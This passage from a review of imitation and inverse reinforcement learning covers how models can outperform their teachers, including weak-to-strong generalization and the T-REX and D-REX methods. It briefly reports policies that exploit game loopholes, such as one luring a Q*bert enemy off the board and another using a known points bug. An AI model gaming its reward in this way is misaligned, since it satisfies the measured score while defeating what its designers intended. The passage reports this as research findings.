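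The researchers attribute the failure at 1500 to a lack of diversity. They measured how much players' moves varied in positions that occurred often in the data. The moves varied most in the games of players rated up to 1000, less in those up to 1300 and least in those up to 1500. They say a 1000-rated player may be a noisy version of a 1500-rated one, but a 1500-rated player isn't a noisy version of a 2000-rated one. Stronger players presumably share more of their remaining mistakes, because those come from things none of them understands.

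This is plausible, but three models are weak evidence for it, and the measure covers few positions after about move 16, by which point nearly every game is unique. It may also be that a model this small, playing without a board, can't get much past 1500 whatever it learns from. That would explain why both successful models stopped at around 1500, the same level at which the third failed to improve on its data. Training the same model on much stronger players would help distinguish the two explanations.

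An older chess project gives some independent support for the basic effect. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) describes Maia, nine networks trained to predict human moves, each on 12 million games from one rating band between 1100 and 1900. The aim was to play like people of a given strength, so beating them was a somewhat unwanted side effect. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives the network trained on 1100-rated players a Lichess rating of 1487 in fast games. Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* explains that playing against it is "more like playing a committee of 1100-rated players" than playing one of them.

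A committee of amateurs still plays far worse than a master. According to *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, Leela, an engine that learns by self-play, needs 12 million games to go from random moves to a rating of about 3000. Zhang and colleagues write that their results show the removal of errors and give no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. They also found that several language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages more accurately at lower temperatures, but they didn't compare the models with the people who wrote their training text.

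### Combining teachers who know different things

Removing errors is only one way a learned policy can outperform every teacher it imitates. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) distinguishes *skill denoising*, the voting effect, from *skill selection* and *skill generalization*. Three of its four authors had also worked on the chess study, so it extends that work rather than independently replicating it.

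The researchers built an artificial world in which they controlled what every teacher knew. It was a large network of facts, structured like real encyclopedia entries but with invented names, so the language models they used could not have seen the facts before. Simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, wrote paragraphs about this world. The researchers trained a model on the paragraphs and tested how many of the true facts it could complete.

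Denoising requires experts to write about the same things and make independent errors. In this experiment, every expert had the same share of the facts right and held randomly substituted beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, the model answered over 80% of the questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. The experts rarely made the same error, so the true answer was usually the most common one. When the model sampled at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed near that of a single expert.

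Selection works even when most people share a misconception, as long as those who know a subject write more about it than those who don't. The linearity argument assumed that every teacher contributes equally in every situation. Drop that assumption and write $g(i\mid x)$ for the share of the examples in situation $x$ that come from teacher $i$, and $r_x(f_i)$ for that teacher's expected reward there. The imitator's expected reward is then

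$$R(\bar f) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_i g(i\mid x)\; r_x(f_i)\Big]$$

An imitating model's average score can be higher than any single teacher's. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of legal and medical questions, each scores 60%. If both write equally about law and medicine, a model that samples from what they wrote also scores 60%. If instead the lawyer writes 80% of the legal text and the doctor 80% of the medical text, the model scores $0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 30\% = 78\%$, without lowering the temperature.

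For two teachers, Abreu and colleagues prove that a model sampling in this way can beat both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big] > 0$$

In words, the condition is that each teacher tends to contribute more where that teacher is better. In the experiments, the model came close to perfect accuracy with enough experts, even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. It did better when the experts kept more closely to what they knew. (The experts' false beliefs still seem to have been random substitutions, so part of this gain may be denoising.) Real writing probably meets the condition quite often, since lawyers, for example, write most of the text about law. But the condition fails on subjects that attract many confident amateurs.

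Generalization can let a model answer a question that no single teacher can, by combining facts that different teachers know. If one expert knows which town a person was born in and another knows which country the town is in, neither alone can name the country of birth. The researchers trained a model with a billion parameters on the experts' separate facts and on 80,000 worked examples of two-step questions that a single expert could answer. On questions that needed two experts, the model got 34% right, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. More varied wording in the training paragraphs raised this to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it above 60%.

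Accuracy on the new questions also kept rising as the researchers added more worked examples. Abreu and colleagues think the model has to see enough combinations for combining to become simpler than memorising. They also note that writing out the intermediate step turns the task back into selection, because each step is then a fact that some expert knows. Generalization in one step is therefore the weakest of the three results, but it may be the most interesting, because it is the only one in which the model gives correct answers that none of its teachers could have given. None of the three results covers discovering a skill that all the teachers lack, which the paper leaves to future work.

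### When the student already knows more than the teacher

A student can also beat a teacher by drawing on what it learned elsewhere. At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a weak model in place of the person. They trained a small language model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model from the GPT-4 family on those labels and compared it with an identical model trained on correct answers, whose score served as the ceiling. They reported the *performance gap recovered*:

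$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher's score}}$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0.

The students beat their teachers in nearly every setting, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when the teacher was only a little smaller and almost nothing when it was tiny. When predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, they usually recovered about 10%. Training the student to be confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, raised the median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when teacher and student differed most in size.

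It is debatable whether this counts as imitation alone. The teacher's labels mostly indicate which task to do, while the ability comes from the large model's earlier training on an enormous amount of text, much of it written by people. The student beats the teacher that labelled its examples, but the people who wrote that text were also its teachers in a wider sense, and the experiment doesn't compare it with them. Burns and colleagues list this reliance on human text as a weakness of their analogy, because a model more capable than any person could not have learned its best abilities by reading people who had them.

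Beating the teacher can also be less impressive than it sounds, because the student may have been better before training began. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) also reports the student's score before training. In one general-knowledge test, the teacher scored 43.1% and the untrained student 73.8%. Training on the teacher's labels raised the student's score to 74.7%, while training on correct labels raised an identical model's score to 81.2%. The student therefore recovered 83% of the gap between the teacher and the model trained on correct labels, but only 12% of the gap between its own starting score and that model. The second figure is the better measure of what the teacher's labels contributed. It varies a lot, and was between about 70% and 87% for another family of models in the same test.

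### When weak-to-strong training fails

A student that copied its teacher perfectly would copy the mistakes too and gain nothing. Burns and colleagues point out that training leads to this result in the limit of unlimited data, and they saw signs of it in practice. When students were much larger than their teachers, they often improved at first and then got worse before they had seen every example once. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the performance gap on the language tasks, but finding that moment required the correct answers. Surprisingly, though, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did, despite having more capacity to copy them.

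Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, make the connection between disagreement and improvement precise. They show that the expected difference in error between teacher and student depends on the misfit, meaning how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's. The simplest case shows why. Suppose the teacher's prediction $w$ equals the student's prediction $s$ plus random noise that has nothing to do with the truth $y$. Then

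$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w-y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(s-y)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(w-s)^2\big]$$

The student's advantage equals the last term, so a student that always agrees with its teacher has no advantage. Not every disagreement helps, though, because the equation holds only if what the student leaves out is noise. Xu and colleagues conclude that a student is more likely to outperform its teacher when it comes close to the teacher's average prediction, with the random part removed. Goldberg's equations approximated the psychologists' judgments in this way.

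Several recent proofs, all for networks much simpler than a language model, show that the conditions under which a student beats its teacher can be narrow. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study linear models trained until they fit their labels completely. When teacher and student are of the same type, the student beats the teacher only if the number of labels lies within a certain range. Below that range the student has too little to learn from, and above it the student learns the teacher's noise, so adding data, which normally improves a model, can remove the advantage.

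The length of training has a similar effect. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, prove results for small image networks and find that when data is plentiful, the student corrects the teacher's wrong labels early in training, but further training can undo the improvement. When data is scarce, fitting the labels completely may be harmless or harmful, depending on the amount of data. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, find conditions under which the student's error shrinks with the square of the teacher's, so that cutting the teacher's error to a tenth cuts the student's to about a hundredth. Under other conditions, they find that the improvement is smaller or absent.

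Systematic mistakes are probably the bigger worry in practice, since neither the right amount of data nor early stopping is sure to remove them. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) examines teachers that have learned a misleading association, such as one between a disease and the kind of scanner a particular hospital uses. If the student's examples contain the same association, the teacher's mistakes follow a regular pattern that the student can easily learn. The paper works out when the student still outperforms the teacher, and proposes a remedy. In experiments with different kinds of mistakes, Burns and colleagues likewise found that students improved more when the teacher's errors were hard to imitate.

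An engineer can try to remove the bad labels before training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activity whether each of the teacher's answers was correct, and kept only the answers that looked most reliable. In the general-knowledge test described above, this raised the student's score from 74.7% to 80.9%, almost level with the 81.2% from correct labels. The small network works less well when the format of the task changes. It also needs correct answers to a related set of questions to learn from, so the method adds some ground truth to the imitation.

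Correct answers can also influence the result through the choice of training method. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to a team of AI agents at Anthropic. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, and their best result recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days. The student was not trained on any correct labels, but the agents could submit predictions without limit and see how each version scored against the correct answers. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on a much larger model, using Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they did not draw out enough of the larger model's existing knowledge, and they have not yet tried richer ways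 of doing so.

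## Can a learner surpass its demonstrations without being told the true reward?

A teacher can perform a task badly and still make its purpose clear. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to recover that purpose by inferring a reward or cost function that would explain the recorded behaviour. A planning or reinforcement-learning algorithm then searches for the behaviour that scores best on that function. If the function captures what the teachers were trying to do, the resulting behaviour can be better than anything they did.

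### Why matching the teachers gives average performance

Many methods in this field aim lower than that. They assume that the teacher's cost is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights, and look for a policy whose features match those of the $N$ demonstrations on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f_k(\xi)\big] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_k(\tilde\xi_i)\quad\text{for every feature } k$$

If a policy matches the demonstrations' average on every feature, it also matches their average total cost, whatever the weights are, so it is neither better nor worse than the average demonstration. In the robot-arm example with equal weights, a matching policy would cost 22.7, the teachers' average, while A and B cost 18 each.

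Pooling demonstrations can do more damage when good teachers want different things. In *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest*, Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues (2026) consider several experts who make different trade-offs, with no policy dominating any of the experts. They point out that naively combining the experts' conflicting demonstrations can produce a policy that is dominated by another.

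Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a widely used method from 2008, can in principle do better than the average demonstration. It assumes that the probability of people choosing a behaviour rises exponentially with its reward, and it fits the reward weights to the demonstrations accordingly. A planner can then find the behaviour with the highest reward under those weights, which may be better than every demonstration. But Ziebart and colleagues argue that the exponential makes the method very sensitive to outliers. A terrible demonstration should be almost impossible under the model, so the fit shifts the weights to make it more likely, and the weights then no longer reflect the trade-offs of the good teachers.

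### How subdominance works

Ziebart and colleagues replaced matching with a one-sided penalty. For cost feature $k$, the subdominance of a behaviour $\xi$ with respect to a demonstration $\tilde\xi$ is

$$\mathrm{subdom}_k(\xi,\tilde\xi)=\Big[\alpha_k\big(f_k(\xi)-f_k(\tilde\xi)\big)+1\Big]_+$$

where $[x]_+$ means $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The penalty is zero only if the behaviour beats the demonstration by at least $1/\alpha_k$, which is the *margin*. Below that it rises in a straight line with slope $\alpha_k$. The penalties for all the features add up to the subdominance for that demonstration (another version takes the largest penalty instead), and training minimises the average over all demonstrations.

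The margin is there because a policy that barely beats the training demonstrations would probably lose to some new ones. It also blocks a trivial solution, because if the formula lacked the 1, setting every slope to zero would remove the penalty without improving the policy.

Policy P took 9 seconds with a jerk of 7. With both slopes set to 1, its subdominance is:

| Demonstration | Penalty for seconds | Penalty for jerk | Subdominance |
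|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 s, jerk 8) | $[9-10+1]_+=0$ | $[7-8+1]_+=0$ | 0 |
| B (14 s, jerk 4) | $[9-14+1]_+=0$ | $[7-4+1]_+=4$ | 4 |
| C (20 s, jerk 12) | $[9-20+1]_+=0$ | $[7-12+1]_+=0$ | 0 |

The average is 1.33, all of it because B moves more smoothly than P. P is 5 seconds faster than B, but the formula doesn't count that, so P's speed can't offset its extra jerk. At these slopes, C could be ten times as slow and ten times as jerky without changing the result, whereas under feature matching that change would raise the target a lot.

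The slopes are not fixed in advance, and neither are the weights of the cost function that the planner uses. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. A planner finds the cheapest behaviour under the current cost weights $w_k$.
2. For each feature, the algorithm picks out the *support demonstrations*, which are those the behaviour does not beat by more than the margin.
3. For each support demonstration, it multiplies the slope $\alpha_k$ by $e^{\eta\,(f_k(\tilde\xi)-f_k(\xi)-\lambda\alpha_k)}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size and $\lambda$ a small penalty that keeps the margins wide. The slope therefore rises when the behaviour beats a support demonstration and falls when it loses to one.
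4. For each support demonstration, it also multiplies the cost weight $w_k$ by $e^{\eta\alpha_k}$, so the planner tries harder on features where the behaviour has not yet won clearly.

For P, a jerk slope of 1 is too steep, because P beats A by 1 point but loses to B by 3. The slope falls to 0.2, which makes the margin 5. P beats C by exactly 5, so C becomes a support demonstration and balances the others. The jerk penalties against A, B and C are now 0.8, 1.6 and 0, and the average subdominance drops to 0.8. Since the whole penalty comes from jerk, the fourth step mainly raises the weight on jerk, and the planner looks for a smoother movement. If it found policy Q (9 seconds, jerk 4), the average would drop to 0.33. The remaining penalty would come from B, because Q only matches B's jerk.

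(With only three demonstrations, a very bad one can still influence the slopes. With many, the algorithm normally finds the balance it needs among the better ones.)

Minimising the average subdominance is a reasonable way to pursue a high superhuman rate, γ. Whenever the policy fails to dominate a demonstration, that demonstration's subdominance is above 1, so the average is at least the share of demonstrations the policy fails to dominate.

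The number of support demonstrations also gives a guarantee about new demonstrations. If we leave out a demonstration that is not a support demonstration and retrain, the policy stays the same, so it still dominates the one left out. The retrained policy can therefore fail to dominate a left-out demonstration only if it was a support demonstration. This means that the share of new demonstrations the policy dominates is, on average, at least the share of training demonstrations that are not support demonstrations. For example, if 40 of 200 training demonstrations are support demonstrations, the policy is guaranteed to dominate at least 80% of new demonstrations on average.

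The guarantee assumes that the new demonstrations come from the same population as the old ones. It can also be very weak. In the robot-arm example, all three demonstrations are support demonstrations for P, so the guarantee is 0%, even though P dominates two of them.

### The cursor experiment

Ziebart and colleagues compared subdominance training with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on the cursor recordings. Both methods used the same six costs. They learned from 200 of the 300 tasks and planned movements for the other 100. Subdominance training had a 78% superhuman rate on those 100 tasks, compared with 50% for the maximum-entropy method.

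The two methods learned different cost functions. The maximum-entropy method put a large weight on squared acceleration towards the target, because that helped to explain how people moved. Subdominance training gave it very little weight, since movements that beat people's on velocity usually beat them on acceleration too. It concentrated instead on the trade-off between velocity and distance from the target, where beating people was difficult. Subdominance training also depended less on which demonstrations it saw. Training on a single task instead of 200 raised the cost of its movements by 1.03% on average, compared with 3.68% for the maximum-entropy method.

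An engineer could instead discard the bad demonstrations. The researchers tested this by removing the slowest recordings of each task from the training data. The maximum-entropy method improved to 72%, with the sharpest gain coming from removing the worst recordings. Subdominance training slowly got worse, because the removed recordings included some that resembled the test demonstrations. The maximum-entropy method was ahead once 70% or more of the training recordings had been removed.

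When the researchers cleaned the test data in the same way, subdominance training stayed ahead at every level. This fits the guarantee's condition that the training and test data come from the same population, which cleaning only the training data violates. Cleaning was also unusually easy here because completion time is a good sign of quality in pointing, whereas most tasks have no such sign.

The experiment is good evidence that the method works with human demonstrators. But the task was about as favourable as one could choose, because the planner had an exact model of how the cursor moves and six simple features covered nearly everything that mattered.

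### From cursors to classifiers and simulated robots

Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart (2023), in *Superhuman Fairness*, applied subdominance to decisions about people. Common definitions of fairness generally can't all hold at once, so designers normally have to choose a trade-off between them and accuracy. The researchers wanted to avoid that choice by beating existing decisions on every measure. Their four costs were the error rate and the gaps between groups in how often the classifier gives a positive decision, in its rates of true and false positives, and in how often its predictions turn out to be right.

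One dataset had 45,222 census records, and the task was to predict whether a household earns over $50,000. The other had records of 6,172 criminal defendants, and the task was to predict who would reoffend. Without added noise, the new classifier beat 96% of the reference decisions on all four measures in the census data and 100% in the criminal data. When the researchers corrupted 20% of the labels and group memberships behind the reference decisions, it beat 100% in the census data and 98% in the criminal data.

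The experiment does not fully support the title, because existing fairness algorithms, rather than humans, generated the reference decisions, 50 sets for each dataset. A score of 100% may also mean only that the references were weak. In the criminal data without noise, two older methods also beat all 50 sets, and one of them had a lower error rate than the new classifier and smaller gaps on two of the three fairness measures. The training also used the correct labels to compute the four costs, so the learner knew the outcomes and used the reference decisions only to learn how to balance those costs.

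Memarrast and colleagues also note that their method assumes the people it learns from mean well and merely make mistakes. If those people are biased, a classifier could beat them on every fairness measure and still be unfair.

The main obstacle for robots is the planner, which must find the optimal behaviour for any set of weights. This is easy for a cursor but very hard for a walking robot. Shah and colleagues therefore dropped the planner and used subdominance directly as the signal for reinforcement learning. They also compared short stretches of behaviour, so a demonstration with one excellent stretch can contribute even if the rest is poor.

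The measure of success was the rate at which the policy dominates demonstrations divided by the rate at which one demonstration dominates another, so a score of 1 is typical of the teachers. On five simulated tasks, with demonstrations from partly trained programs, the main version of subdominance training scored between 1.03 (landing a spacecraft) and 2.64 (balancing a pole on a cart). Behavioural cloning scored 0.19 or less on four of the tasks, but 8.73 on the fifth, a walking robot. GAIL, which trains a policy until a second network can no longer distinguish its behaviour from the teacher's, scored 6.40 on a hopping robot and 0 on two other tasks. Subdominance training was therefore the most consistent method, though it did not score highest on every task.

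The pole task shows why someone might prefer dominance to a single score. T-REX, a method that infers one reward from ranked demonstrations, kept the pole upright almost perfectly, but it slid the cart much more than the demonstrations did and dominated very few of them, with a value of 0.04.

A high rate of dominance doesn't prove good performance either. In another version, Shah and colleagues had the program learn its own cost features from comparisons between demonstrations. On the landing task, this version had the highest value of all, 2.24 on the original features, yet its average score in the simulator was −269, compared with 113 for the demonstrations. The original features presumably leave out something that affects the score.

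Shah and colleagues also ran one experiment with human teachers, in which non-experts landed the spacecraft with a game controller. The people averaged 173 points, and their best attempt earned 303. The main version of the method averaged 193. The other four versions averaged between −487 and 6, and every rival method also did worse than the people. The result is modest because only one of the five versions beat the average human, and it fell far short of the best human attempt.

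A single behaviour can't dominate teachers who make opposite trade-offs. A newer paper from the same group, *Imitation Beyond Expectation Using Pluralistic Stochastic Dominance* (Farajzadeh, Saeed and colleagues, 2025), tries to solve this by training a policy that varies its behaviour and pairing each variation with a demonstration. In the robot-arm example, such a policy might sometimes move fast, aiming to improve on A, and sometimes move smoothly, aiming to improve on B. The goal is *stochastic dominance*, meaning that for any level of reward, the policy should be at least as likely to reach it as the demonstrations are. A follow-up, *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization* (Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), applies the idea to people's rankings of a policy's outputs and seeks an improvement for each user, without estimating a reward.

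### Learning the reward from a ranking

Subdominance requires a list of cost features whose direction is known, as Syed and Schapire's method did. Someone who can't write such a list may still be able to tell which of two attempts went better. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, designed T-REX for this case. It trains a neural network to give each situation $s$ a reward $R(s)$, so that better attempts get higher totals. For each pair in which attempt $j$ ranks above attempt $i$, the loss is

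$$-\log\frac{\exp\sum_{s\in j}R(s)}{\exp\sum_{s\in i}R(s)+\exp\sum_{s\in j}R(s)}$$

The loss is small when the network gives the better attempt a much higher total reward. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains a policy on the network's reward, with no further help from people.

Ranking the demonstrations makes extrapolation possible. Suppose a robot moves 1, 2 and 3 metres in three recordings, and a person ranks them in that order. A reward that increases with distance explains the ranking and implies that 10 metres would be even better, although no recording shows that. Most inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a reward that makes the recordings appear nearly optimal, and nothing in that objective favours going past 3 metres. A ranking also rules out a reward of zero everywhere, which would make any behaviour optimal.

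Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari video games, with 12 recordings per game from partly trained programs. The true scores determined the ranking, but the researchers hid the score on the screen from the network. The trained policy beat the best recording in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. They then tried recordings of human novices in five games, and here it beat the best human recording in three. These are some of the results:

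| Game | Teachers | Best recording | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | programs | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | programs | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | programs | 13,235 | 0 |
| Video Pinball | novices | 4,210 | 20,000 |
| Q\*bert | novices | 875 | 6,869 |
| Space Invaders | novices | 470 | 1,092 |
| Ms Pacman | novices | 1,360 | 551 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | novices | 2,600 | 0 |

The method can work with an imperfect ranking. In one simulated robot task, it tolerated errors in about 15% of the pairs. When crowd workers compared the programs' recordings, their majority verdicts were right for 59% to 88% of the pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best recording in five of eight games. For the simulated robots, ranking the recordings by when the program made them was often enough, on the assumption that a learner gets better with practice.

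Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) removed the human ranking in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*. Their method, D-REX, first clones the teacher, then runs the clone with increasing amounts of noise, replacing for instance 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% or all of its actions with random ones. More noise should mean worse play, so the noise levels supply a ranking. T-REX then learns a reward from that ranking and trains a policy on it. The idea is that whatever disappears as the noise increases is probably what the teacher was trying to achieve.

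D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. Its average improvement over the best demonstration in the Atari games was 39%, excluding one game in which it exploited a loophole. All the teachers were again partly trained programs, so the experiments don't show that noise produces a useful ranking from human demonstrations.

The paper also gives a condition under which an inferred reward is certain to lead past the teacher. Let $J^*$ be the best possible average return and $J_D$ the average return of the demonstrations, both measured by the true reward. The learned policy beats $J_D$ if

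$$J^* - J_D \;>\; \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\epsilon_R}{1-d}$$

Here $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the largest difference between the features the learned policy collects and those an optimal policy would collect. $\epsilon_R$ is the largest error of the inferred reward in any situation, and $d$ is the discount factor, the fraction of its value a reward keeps if it comes one step later. The condition also assumes that the inferred reward is a weighted sum of features and that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1.

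The condition requires the teacher to fall far enough short of the best possible return, given the error in the inferred reward. With $d = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 per situation adds 2 to the right-hand side, so the demonstrations must fall more than 2 points short. If the teacher is nearly perfect, the inferred reward must be very accurate. In practice, $\epsilon_R$ is the hard part because it covers every situation, including those that no demonstration reached.

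### When the inferred reward is wrong outside the data

The recordings of the robot moving 1, 2 and 3 metres might also show it leaning further forward the faster it went. A reward for leaning would then explain the ranking as well as a reward for distance, but a policy trained to lean as far as possible would fall over instead of travelling further.

Something like this happened in Pong, where Brown and colleagues found that T-REX's reward favoured longer games with close scores, presumably because the better players in the recordings had kept the rallies going longer. The policy lost by 2 points on average, which was still better than the best recording's loss of 6. D-REX's teacher was better at the game, with an average result of +3.7 and a best of +14, but its policy averaged −9.5. Pong was also the only game in which a reward of one point for every moment of play did at least as well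 as D-REX.

T-REX's policy scored zero in Hero, a maze game with several objectives. The two games in which it failed to beat the novices, Ms Pacman and Montezuma's Revenge, also involve mazes and competing objectives. On a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", the policy travelled 7.3 units, while the best demonstration travelled 54.6. In Enduro, where the crowd workers' rankings were the least accurate, the policy trained on those rankings scored almost zero.

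To see how well the rewards extrapolated, Brown and colleagues compared predicted and true scores for attempts much better than any of the recordings. The predictions were accurate in five of the eight games and much less so in Pong, Hero and Q\*bert. The Q\*bert policy still scored about 32,000, when the best recording had scored 800. It had found a way to lure an enemy off the edge of the board repeatedly, which no recording showed. D-REX's huge score in the same game came from a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. Both policies far outscored their teachers, but they would disappoint a person who wanted to learn to play the game as the demonstrator was trying to play it.

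More comparisons reduce the ambiguity, at least in theory. Brown and colleagues prove that each random comparison of the right kind halves the set of possible reward weights, so seven comparisons would remove 99% of the set. They acknowledge that nobody can draw such comparisons at random from the true reward. Real recordings are often similar, so many comparisons rule out the same weights as earlier ones.

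Without a ranking or some other assumption, the problem has no solution. Brown and colleagues cite earlier proofs that behaviour alone can't determine the reward, whether or not the teacher acts optimally. A person who always moves slowly may be clumsy and want to be fast, or capable and want to be careful, and the recordings would look the same.

### Teachers held back by their controls

Sometimes an engineer knows why the demonstrations are poor. *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) studies skilled teachers who have to use clumsy controls. A joystick may move a robot arm along only one axis at a time, so even an expert has to move it across, then forward, then down, while the robot could move in all three directions at once. The teacher's actions are a poor guide, but the recordings still show what progress looks like.

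The LfCD-GRIP method assigns a value of $\delta^n$ to a situation $n$ steps before the end of a demonstration, with $\delta$ slightly below 1, so values rise towards 1 at the goal. A network learns to predict these values, and the robot's reward for each step is the increase in value. Because the reward depends only on situations, it does not penalize movements the joystick could not make.

An earlier method used the same reward but trained the network to give values near zero to the situations the robot reached in its own attempts, which discouraged it from leaving the teacher's path. LfCD-GRIP instead interpolates the values of these situations between the points where the robot leaves and rejoins the path. Suppose $\delta = 0.95$, and the robot leaves the path 20 steps from the goal, then rejoins it four steps later, 8 steps from the goal. The value at the first point is $0.95^{20} = 0.36$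 and at the second $0.95^{8} = 0.66$. The method gives the situation halfway along the shortcut a value of $0.95^{14} = 0.49$, so the robot earns a reward for progress along the whole shortcut.

The method fills in values only between two situations where the network is confident. To test this confidence, it runs the network several times with random parts switched off and checks that the predictions vary no more than they do on the teacher's recordings. It also introduces the filled-in values gradually. When the researchers used them from the start, the robot relied on bad early guesses and failed to learn the task.

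In a simulated maze, the teacher could use only a tenth of the robot's acceleration and took 264 steps on average. The robot took about 100. The earlier method took 113, so most of the improvement over the teacher came from rewarding progress instead of copying actions, and only a little from filling in the values. The new step mattered more on a simple grid where the robot could move diagonally and the teacher could not. The teacher's route took 32 steps and the robot's about 25, while none of the other methods beat the teacher. (With some settings the advantage shrank or disappeared.)

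Li and colleagues also tested the method on a real robot arm that had to grasp and lift a cube. People gave 550 demonstrations in a simulator, using a game controller that moved the arm along one axis at a time. The policy was trained in the simulator and then controlled the real arm, with the cube in one of three fixed positions. It finished in 12 seconds, while a behavioural clone took 100. They call this ten times faster, though it is closer to eight. The robot is more capable than a human only in a narrow sense, because a person could pick up the cube by hand in a second or two.

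Li and colleagues distinguish their problem from the one T-REX and D-REX address, writing that such methods assume the best behaviour is already present in noisy demonstrations. That seems inaccurate for T-REX, with which one simulated robot travelled almost four times as far as in its best demonstration. But Li and colleagues have a point about the controls, because a method related to D-REX, which also ranks behaviour by how much noise it contains, failed to learn a successful policy from the constrained demonstrations.

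A bigger worry is that the method treats all of the teacher's slowness as caused by the controls. The maze and other simulated tasks restricted the teacher's actions to imitate the limits that engineers impose for safety and reliability. If a teacher moves slowly because the cup is full or because someone is standing nearby, a robot that learns only to reach the goal sooner will remove that caution along with the delay caused by the controls. The method also needs a clear goal, so it would not suit a task such as driving courteously.

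More recent work tries to learn progress from much broader data. It uses large collections of robot recordings or pretrained vision-language models so that the reward generalises beyond a particular set of demonstrations. Li and colleagues cite Robometer, a 2026 system developed partly by members of their own team, as an example, and they see their own approach as a different solution to the same problem.

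### What each method takes for granted

These methods do without the true reward by assuming something else in its place:

| Method | What people supply besides demonstrations | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning | Cost features | Bad demonstrations are rare, and worse ones much rarer |
| Subdominance | Cost features, with less always better | The list leaves out nothing important |
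| T-REX | A ranking | What explains the ranking remains good beyond the best demonstration |
| D-REX | Nothing | The teacher is better than random, noise makes the clone worse, and the inferred reward extrapolates |
| LfCD-GRIP | A task with a clear goal | Reaching the goal sooner is better, and the teacher was slow only because of the controls |

All of these methods except the offline version of Shah and colleagues' also need a simulator, a model of the task or many real-world trials to find the better behaviour.

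Some of these assumptions are easier to check than others. An engineer who has used subdominance can hold back some demonstrations and count how many the policy dominates, without knowing the true reward. This tests the policy on every listed feature, but it can't reveal a missing one. Held-back demonstrations are much less useful for T-REX and D-REX, because the doubt is about whether the learned reward is accurate for behaviour better than any demonstration.

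The 2019 experiments avoided this difficulty because the games had a score. Brown and colleagues trained three policies for each task and reported the one that did best on the true reward. An engineer who didn't know the reward could not have picked the best policy this way, or used the score to find that the Pong policy was worse than its teacher. People would have had to watch the new policy and compare it with the demonstrations, or measure the outcome they cared about.

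## What do outcome rewards and self-play add to learning from people?

If designers can measure the outcome they want, a policy can learn from that measurement directly instead of inferring the goal from demonstrations. Board games suit this well because the rules determine who won. They also allow a fairly clean comparison of the two approaches, since researchers have trained programs for the same game both on human moves and on results.

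### Two ways to learn backgammon

In backgammon, two players roll dice to race their checkers around a board. A player can send a lone enemy checker back to the start by landing on it, or block its path. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) compares two neural networks he trained to play the game. Neurogammon learned from recorded expert games and won the backgammon championship at the 1989 International Computer Olympiad. Its input was the raw position plus some hand-made features that encode concepts experts use.

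TD-Gammon learned by self-play, with the same network playing both sides. The network estimates each side's chance of winning from a position, and the program plays whichever legal move leads to the best estimate. The network's weights are random at first, so the program plays badly in early games, which can last thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 to 60.

The program then has to work out which of those moves deserve credit for the result. It uses *temporal-difference learning*, which compares each estimate with the next one. After every move, the weights $w$ change by

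$$w_{t+1}-w_t=\alpha\,(Y_{t+1}-Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

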